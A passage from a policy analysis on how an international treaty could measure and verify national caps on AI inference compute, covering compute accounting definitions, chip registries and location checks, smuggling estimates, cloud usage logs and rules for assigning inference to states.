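Money is easy to audit when one company buys from another. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that pays to query someone else's model. The developer may not know how much compute the seller used, but it has the invoice. They also show that cost and compute can diverge, since machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written text is expensive and takes none. They therefore recommend separate thresholds for money and compute, with a duty triggered by crossing either. By contrast, New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, but the amended version of March 2026 dropped the cost test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*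 (2026). Money has a further weakness as a measure of inference, because a company's own research agents generate no invoice and a state can subsidise its chips and electricity.

H100-equivalent hours look like the best binding unit for a national cap, with token logs as a check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends this kind of double reporting for training. The developer estimates compute from both its hardware and the model's parameters, and a large gap between the two estimates may indicate a false report.

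The same can be done for inference. The site in the earlier example, with 20,000 H100s at a claimed 30% of peak speed, performs about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month. With that much compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters should process or produce about 77 trillion tokens. If the logs show only 40 trillion, the operator would need to explain the gap, which might be due to long contexts or incomplete logs. A small gap would mean little, because even for training the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error.

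### Aguirre's accounting definitions

A national total of compute can be the same for a million separate chatbots as for one enormous system working on a single problem. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, is most worried about the enormous system. His definitions in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* are meant to capture all the compute behind a single output.

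They begin with the "compute causal graph" of an AI model's output, which is the set of digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. It includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If some of the data came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computation behind that data, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a human has made "a significant change to the input". If in doubt, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

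Aguirre derives three quantities from the causal graph. Training Compute is all the computation in the graph of a trained network. Output Compute is all the computation in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output.

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on human-written text answers a person's question in a thousand tokens, using 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The Output Compute is 10^26 + 2 × 10^14 FLOP, almost all of it from training. At 50 tokens a second, the Inference Compute Rate is 10^13 FLOP/s.

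Aguirre suggests approximating the Inference Compute Rate by the speed of the whole cluster. This works if the cluster is busy with one problem. If it is serving 10 million unrelated users, the approximation is 10 million times too high, because one user's answer is not part of another's causal graph. Under a strict reading, the definition therefore applies to each connected system separately, so a state could run any number of separate systems just below the limit.

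The definitions matter most for an agent that builds on its own earlier work. Each note it writes becomes an input to later steps, so all the computation behind its notes counts toward later outputs. Aguirre has proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output. An agent system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach that limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If training the model took half of the total, the system would reach it in 58 days.

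Suppose a researcher gives the agents new instructions every Monday. If the instructions count as a significant change that resets the tally, the total never rises above the training compute plus one week's work, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the system can run indefinitely. On a stricter reading, the agents' old notes are still inputs, and the tally resets only if a person substantially rewrites them. The definition doesn't specify which reading is right or what makes a change significant. Presumably writing a new research plan is enough and typing "continue" isn't, but it's unclear whether a plan copied from the agents' own suggestions would count. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they passed useful ideas between groups of agents during the Navier–Stokes project.

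Human choices can also remove compute from the count. If a company trains several models and people discard all but one, Aguirre leaves out the discarded ones. If a program makes the selection, the discarded models would seem to count too, because a different score for any of them could have changed the result. Ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^26 if a person picks the model and 10^27 if a program does. A company close to the limit could keep a person making the selection to lower its count.

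The causal graph describes well what one would want to know about a single very powerful system. It is much less practical as a unit for inspectors, who would need the history of every input, including text from other companies' models. Aguirre expects reporting to start with good-faith quarterly estimates, with cryptographically certified totals attached to each output only later.

### Where training ends and inference begins

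Negotiators who settle on chip-hours still have to decide which of those hours are inference. Erben and colleagues warn that the boundary between training and deployment is "rapidly dissolving", and reinforcement learning is a large part of the reason. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* uses this formula for the total compute of a training run:

C = 6N_s D + 2N_t D + 2N_s D_gen

The first term covers ordinary training, where N_s is the size of the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second covers distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" of size N_t, which has to run over every training token. The third covers text the model generates itself, including rollouts, and D_gen is the number of tokens processed to generate it.

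In the second and third terms, a model runs without changing its weights, so the work is inference done for training. If a developer trains on every token its model generates, generation accounts for two of every eight operations, or a quarter. If it trains on only the best ten of every hundred attempts, and all are equally long, generation takes 200 operations for every 60 used for training, so more than three quarters of the "training run" is inference.

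Under the Commission's guidelines, whether compute counts depends on its purpose. When developers count the compute behind private synthetic data, they must include any samples they discard, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but their general rule, to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, should cover them. Developers can leave out public synthetic data, the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers, and research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". The last exemption resembles Aguirre's reset, and both become harder to apply when AI agents run the experiments and draw the lessons from them.

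California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" towards its threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive of AI laws. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York adopted almost the same definition in its March amendment, and Illinois has followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a common template for the three states. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Any unit used in a treaty should also allow outsiders to verify this.

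| Compute | EU guidelines | State laws | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Counted under the general rule | Reinforcement learning counted, rollouts not named | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Customer conversations later used for training | Not addressed directly | Not mentioned | Model's replies counted, back to the last significant human input |

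The sharpest disagreement is over distillation, in which a "teacher" model helps train a "student". Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out the teacher's compute creates a loophole, because a developer can put most of its compute into a large model and then report only the smaller amount used to train its student. They point to the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. They credit an earlier Commission draft with counting the teacher's compute, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed that provision. For an inference cap, the teacher's training matters less than the compute the teacher uses to generate text for the student. A treaty that exempted this compute as training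 would leave a great deal of inference uncounted.

Compute used for customer conversations is hard to classify because a company may decide to train on them months later. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for whether an inference workload feeds into training, and their example disclosure puts 2% of compute in that category. But if compute in that category counted as training instead of inference, a company could lower its reported inference for a past month by relabeling workloads.

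The simplest rule for an inference cap is to count all compute used to run a model without updating its weights, whatever the operator later does with the output. Dean and Larsen's classification is close to this, since it treats rollouts, evaluations and internal coding agents as internal inference. An exemption for rollouts would be easy to abuse. A developer could score its research agents' work each day, adjust the weights slightly every evening and call the whole operation reinforcement learning. The drawback of the simple rule is that a state with both a training cap and an inference cap would count rollouts under both, which would most affect developers that rely on reinforcement learning. Negotiators could allow for that when they set the two caps.

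The case for exempting safety work is stronger. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude compute used only to reduce risks to society, provided they justify each exclusion in a report that auditors can check. Under an inference cap, the obvious candidates are models that monitor for misuse, which use 4% of compute in Dean and Larsen's example. If this compute counted, an operator close to its cap could free up capacity by monitoring less. But an exemption would give operators a reason to label other work as monitoring, so it would probably need its own limit.

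## Counting the chips: what tracking hardware across borders can establish

A cap in H100-equivalent hours requires counting both chips and hours, and chips are much easier to count. AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A handful of companies design them, and even fewer factories can make them. In contrast, FLOP and tokens leave little trace outside the operator's own logs.

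Chips are also easier to follow than the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at linking many small sites into one large system. Estimates based on buildings can also be very rough. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

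### From a count to a ceiling

The most compute that a site can perform in a given period is

number of chips × peak speed × time

Running 20,000 H100s for a 30-day month at their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each would produce 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the ceiling on what the site can do. A model with 100 billion active parameters could process about 256 trillion tokens with that much compute. If the chips are idle 40% of the time and reach 10% of their peak speed when busy, the site performs 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP and processes 15 trillion tokens, or 6% of the ceiling. Under an allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month, the state would be using less than a third of its limit even though the ceiling is five times that limit.

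An inspector who wants a true upper bound has to calculate it from the chip's speed in its fastest number format. At 8 bits, the bound for this site doubles to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so operators currently have little reason to leave chips idle. But a busy chip can still run far below its peak speed, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Li combined these ratings with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference had risen 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing speed had risen only 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore deliver about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. If a state renewed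 its chips as the rest of the world did, it could run nearly 80% more agents while its total in a registry based on peak speed stayed at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Serving software, which schedules requests on the chips, also affects output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that caching saves the most work if the software sends each request to a machine that already holds the results of the agent's earlier calls. The firm's AgentX benchmark replays the pattern of real coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis' partners contributed more than 50 improvements to serving software in the benchmark's first months, according to *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. If such changes doubled throughput at the site above, the same 20,000 chips would process 31 trillion tokens a month.

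Meters on the chips could measure how much compute is used, whereas a chip count gives only an upper limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes these meters as still needing research. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Until then, a chip count is most useful for showing that states with few chips are within the limit. Under an allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month, a state with fewer than about 1,950 H100s could not exceed the limit even if it ran all of them at their 8-bit peak around the clock. Inspectors would not need to monitor that state, provided that the count was complete.

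### From the factory to the scrapheap

A complete count would start at the factory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor, so reported chip numbers can be checked against memory shipments. If a designer reports 100,000 chips with eight stacks each, but memory makers have sent it a million stacks, it has enough for 25,000 more chips and should explain where the extra stacks went. The companies already keep these records for business reasons, so the obstacle is getting access to them. Someone also has to match the factory's count to the shipments. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method, in which employees watch a production run and then follow every sealed crate to its destination. This method is expensive and open to abuse.

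Front companies can also hide the real buyer at this stage. In 2024, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly obtained about 3 million dies (bare chips, before packaging) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy. An accurate production record would have included the dies but listed the proxy as the customer.

Sales records are well-established business documents, but they identify only the first buyer, and chips that a company designs for its own data centres may never be sold. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they are not a practical way to follow millions of chips for years.

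A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and update the entry at every transfer. The technology is simple, but the registry stays accurate only if someone reports each resale, and a dishonest buyer won't. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body could be the American export-control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A treaty would presumably need one that both sides accept.

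Someone has to check the declarations in the registry, and one way is to measure signal delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. A chip in Singapore should answer a local server within a few milliseconds. If smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to the Singapore server would take at least 26 milliseconds.

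*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that timing a chip's replies to a server is much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. The imprecision matters near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, and a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be up to 200 km away, so it could be in China. A more serious problem is that someone could extract a chip's secret key, which would let a different machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security issue. It is also unclear what has happened when a chip stops answering, because it may have been stolen, scrapped or just disconnected.

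IAPS thinks a software-only version is feasible soon and fairly cheap. CSET is more cautious: it prefers pings to the other remote methods it compared, including video inspections, but expects them to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also believes the shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. Under a treaty, a failed ping would be a reason to send an inspector but, on its own, poor evidence of a violation.

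Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator has removed 200 chips from a declared stock of 20,000, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The operator must not know the numbers in advance, or it can bring those chips back. But inspections require enough staff, as well as access, which is hard to get from a rival state. Even for export controls, the American agency that enforces them has "extremely constrained" resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

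Chips also have to leave the registry when they fail or become obsolete, and an operator could exploit this by reporting working chips as retired. If a site with 20,000 chips retires 5% of them a year, its operator could plausibly explain 1,000 missing chips every year. To prevent this, inspectors would have to either watch the operator destroy the retired chips or collect the remains themselves.

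### The world's stock

No government has a registry of the world's AI chips, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figure covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Companies often don't publish exact sales, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

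The total is already out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the stock grows 2.6 to 3.3-fold during 2026, it will reach about 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents in January 2027. A registry one year behind would then miss 60 to 70% of the world's capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies' records would therefore cover most of it. But a list of owners would not show whose inference the chips were running, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

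Figures for individual countries are less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large systems. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%, Epoch AI reported. Those shares are more than a year old and leave out undisclosed systems. A treaty would also have to specify whether to count computing power by location or ownership, since an American company's data centre in Malaysia could count towards either country.

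### Horinger and the chips Nvidia didn't sell

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how well outsiders can count chips without the operator's help. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images bought by Epoch AI to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the units' type, size and number, it estimates that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them already seemed to be operating, based on evidence including blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour.

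The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. Their assumption gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as many.

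| Stock | H100-equivalents | Ceiling in FLOP per month, at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| World, January 2026 | More than 15 million | 3.8 × 10^28 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | About 1.1 million | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| All Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 (36,000 to 141,000) | 2.1 × 10^26 (0.9 to 3.6 × 10^26) |

The comparison with Colossus 2 is fairly safe, because even the top of the interval is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But the top is four times the bottom, even for a site whose owner and address are public, and no one could enforce a cap with a count that imprecise. The estimate would also be too low if some of the racks held newer Nvidia chips, which do more computing per watt.

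A registry built on Nvidia's sales would miss all 113,000 of Horinger's Ascend chips. It would also miss Google's and Amazon's chips, but those companies are American and could be made to report. For Huawei, outsiders have only estimates. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's total is higher by roughly one quarter's shipments at the 2025 rate, so the two estimates are consistent. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI relies heavily on published work by industry analysts.

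The gap is small for now as a share of the world total. Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

But nearly all of the gap is in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei was keeping its AI chips for the Chinese market. A count based on Nvidia's records could therefore be nearly right for Malaysia but badly wrong for China, the state whose compliance an American negotiator would most want to check. To count Huawei's chips, the registry would need records from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes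 them. Counting silicon wafers would not be enough, because many of the chips on each SMIC wafer don't work.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents can also misstate their capacity for inference. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, or 3.3 Ascend 910Cs, but Epoch AI found that the B200 has less than twice the 910C's memory bandwidth. When memory speed limits inference, a registry based on peak computing speed would undervalue the 910C by around 40% relative to the B200. China would benefit from this under a cap, and its rivals would probably ask for an index like Li's.

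### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on the method. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual cases in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

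National trade statistics suggest a far larger flow. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The university purchases cost about $30,000 per chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia for $300 million, or about $37,500 each. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would represent 85,000 to 105,000 chips. If they were H100s, they would have slightly more computing power than Horinger.

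This number is uncertain because two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and because some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But it covers only one route, so it may also leave out chips that moved by others. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion should not be added to the total, because doubts about who owns a company don't show that its chips have moved.

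CSET considers it beyond dispute that chips are being diverted, but considers the volume unknown. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s would be less than 1% of the world's stock in January 2026, so missing them would have a negligible effect on a global estimate. But they could perform up to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, 26 times the national allowance in the earlier example.

### The law on chip location in December 2026

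American law restricts where companies may send advanced chips but does not yet generally require them to verify where the chips are afterwards. According to Ansari, the export controls depend on authorities being able to check on buyers after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability. The rules on sales have also been both loosened and tightened this year. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s, a successor to the H100, to China. November's rule on remote access then tightened the controls on data centres elsewhere.

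The main proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blogger's reading of that version, quotes a provision that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including pings, "periodic" on-site audits and company attestations. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be a surprise, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived. Company attestations would add little to the exporter's word.

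The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before the government makes any of them mandatory.

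The Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to further restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not enacted any of them by 5 December.

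Even if the Act passes, it will provide only part of what a treaty needs. The committee's text applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which probably has the largest stock, or chips that Huawei makes in China. An agreement on inference would have to extend the same checks to American data centres, because China is unlikely to open its own sites to inspectors if American chips go uncounted.

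## Counting use through cloud providers, and finding whose use it is

Counting a state's chips gives an upper bound on how much inference it could have run. To learn how much it did run, inspectors need records of use, which the companies that operate the chips already keep for billing. But different companies hold different parts of the record. Some rent out machines and charge by the hour. Others run models, on their own machines or rented ones, and charge by the token. Some companies do both.

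Suppose a developer rents the 20,000 H100s of the earlier examples for a 30-day month. The cloud provider's invoice shows 14.4 million chip-hours, and it would show the same number whether the developer had trained a model, served customers or left half the chips idle. The developer's own logs show how many tokens the site processed, say 15 trillion, and how many each account bought. An inspector with both records can calculate that the site processed about a million tokens per rented chip-hour. A customer who bought 100 billion tokens therefore used about 100,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 139 H100s running all month. The conversion holds only for that model and that software, so the inspector would have to redo it whenever either changed.

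### What a provider records for each request

Ansari surveyed what four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon Web Services) documented about their services in May 2026. All four count tokens for every request. Anthropic's record has separate fields for input tokens, output tokens, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it, and "thinking" tokens, its name for reasoning tokens. A usable token log needs these categories, but an inspector has to combine them correctly. For example, if an agent's request reads 40,000 tokens from the cache and 2,000 new ones, then generates 5,000 output tokens, of which 4,000 are thinking tokens, the chips do fresh work on 7,000 tokens. Adding up all the fields would give 51,000, because it would include the cached tokens and count the thinking tokens twice.

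The vendors also link each request to an account, usually through an API key, which is a secret code the customer's software sends with every request. None of them reports how much energy a request used, although data centres have the meters to estimate it.

Location is the weakest part of the record. A provider's region setting shows where it accepted and routed a request, which doesn't prove where the chips are. Anthropic's setting has two values, "us" and "global", and "global" doesn't show which state the use should be counted against. Amazon can route a request across several regions. Google logs requests and responses for other companies' models only if the customer uses a regional address instead of a global one, and it writes those logs to a database that the customer owns. An inspector would have to get them from the customer, who may have deleted them. To establish where inference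 ran, a treaty would have to tie each log to chips in a registry.

Some records also disappear quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. An inspector who visited OpenAI once a quarter would find logged text from only the last month. Billing totals presumably last longer, and they matter more than the text for a cap on quantity.

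Ansari rates token counting, region tracking and account identity as "currently deployable", but the label means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. Ansari tested each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary (four roles at three levels of capability). Account identity was adequate against two, partly effective against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six. None of the twenty mechanisms in the survey was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, the most important adversary for an arms-control treaty. Provider records are therefore good evidence about customers but much poorer evidence about a provider working with its government.

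### The totals that companies publish

A few companies announce how many tokens they process. The best-known figures are from late 2025 and early 2026 and are surely far too low by now, but they show what such announcements contain.

| Company and date | Figure as announced | Tokens per 30-day month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 980 trillion | All its products |
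| Google, October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 trillion | All its products |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 259 trillion | Its API |
| Google, results for the last quarter of 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 432 trillion | Direct API use of its own models |

Google (2025) described the 1.3 quadrillion tokens as usage "across all our surfaces" and as more than twentyfold growth in a year. The OpenAI figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* (2025). It covers only the API, the service through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, and excludes use by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Comparing it with Google's total for all products would misleadingly make OpenAI look five times smaller than Google.

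The last row is from the investor Tunguz, who quotes Google's call with investors. Ten billion tokens a minute is about 430 trillion a month, though Tunguz calls that total an annual rate. If the October total still roughly applied, only about a third of Google's tokens went to customers who bought them through the API. The rest went into things like search results, where nobody buys tokens and users may not notice that a model has run.

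Google also said that nearly 350 customers had each used more than 100 billion tokens. If each did so within a month, together they used at least about 35 trillion tokens, or 8% of the API total, and probably much more, since 100 billion is the minimum per customer. Verifying the identities of 350 customers is manageable.

None of these totals could show whether a state is within a cap. If the average token in Google's 1.3 quadrillion passed through 100 billion active parameters, the month's inference came to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the average was 10 billion, because Google uses small models for search, it came to a tenth of that. The announcements also leave out how many of the tokens were cached, where the chips were and which countries the customers came from. It is unclear whether "surfaces" includes Google's own research agents and rollouts. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3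 quadrillion tokens each month*, the number mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor guide to how much people use the products. That is a fair criticism of a marketing claim, but a treaty would need to measure computing effort, and token counts are only a loose measure of it.

Companies calculating their own carbon emissions from AI have run into the same gap. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) finds that estimates will be uncertain by an order of magnitude until providers publish usage data in standard, auditable forms. It also argues that disclosure would benefit providers, because early outside estimates seem to have been much too high. Disclosure could also benefit providers under a cap, since a provider that published nothing could not rebut a rival's inflated estimate.

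### Dean and Larsen's accounts of a company's compute

Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed proposal for such a disclosure. They want to know whether a company has moved compute away from making its models more capable. This aim differs from limiting inference, but their accounts start from the same raw data.

The company first logs the GPU-hours of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry also identifies the user, by API key or login for outside customers. Inference entries include a transcript unless the customer has a zero-retention contract, under which the company agrees not to keep the text. Those customers' entries still include the token count.

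Entries for internal work also carry pointers to other entries. The entry for a research job points to the agents it started and to any agent that started it, and the entry for a misuse monitor points to the work it was watching. These pointers would be very useful for an agreement that addresses concentrated projects, because an auditor could start from one research job, follow the pointers to every agent that worked on it, and add up the compute. The 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes run would then appear as one project instead of 10,000 unrelated entries.

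After converting the GPU-hours into H100-equivalents, the company uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Dean and Larsen count work as "capabilities" if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that this definition has many edge cases. The table below shows their hypothetical disclosure, with the last column added to show what it would mean for an inference cap.

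| Category | Share of compute | Inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | Yes |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | Yes |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | Yes |
| Capabilities research | 64% | Partly |
| Other research | 4% | Partly |
| Idle | 7% | No |

At least 25% of the company's compute went to inference. The true share could be as high as 93%, because the example disclosure has no separate line for internal inference, which apparently falls under the two kinds of research. The log behind the disclosure does label internal inference, so for an inference cap the company could publish that total as well. It would also have to add the site where each job ran and the country of each customer, which the log lacks.

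The company would publish its disclosure with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a mislabelled project used 10% of the compute in that category, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including it at least once. If it used 1%, the chance would be 26%. Even if it were drawn, a reader would have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

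Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel that punishes false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then moving to financial filings or a new law with real penalties. An outside auditor would then check the report. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and proposes legal requirements on how companies allocate compute, which could later become international.

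They concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead the executives. But they worry most that a company could, without explicitly lying, run work on outside compute that its accounts don't cover or classify research generously. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. This figure is an estimate, since nobody has tried the method at a real company.

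For a company with a million H100-equivalents, an error of 6% of its compute would be 60,000 H100s. At 10% of peak speed, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month. That error is tolerable in a cap on a company of that size, but it exceeds the national allowance of 10^25 in the earlier example, so a large company could hide a small state's worth of inference within it. Because all the numbers come from the company's own log, the treaty would also need independent proof that the log is accurate.

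### One job, three states

An accurate log of tokens and chip-hours does not determine which state's allowance the inference should count against. Suppose a software company headquartered in China sells a coding agent to customers in Indonesia and runs it on rented chips in Malaysia. A programmer in Jakarta gives the agent a job that takes 3 million tokens. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the job takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about 1.7 H100-hours at 10% of peak speed.

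| Rule | State charged | Evidence needed | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | Inspection of the site | Rent chips in another country |
| Headquarters of the company | China | Ownership records | Buy through a shell company or reseller |
| Location of the user | Indonesia | Identity, billing or network address | Disguise the address or use someone else's account |

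If each state could pick its own rule, the job might not count anywhere. Malaysia could say the company is Chinese, China could say the chips are in Malaysia, and Indonesia could say none of its companies ran the job. If every state instead counted any job it had some connection to, together they would count the same 1.7 hours three times.

Counting use against the host state's allowance is the easiest rule to check. Every chip is in one place at a time, so national totals add up to the world total without gaps or overlaps. But the rule lets a state that has used up its allowance keep running inference in another country's data centres, and a host like Malaysia would use its own allowance on work for foreigners.

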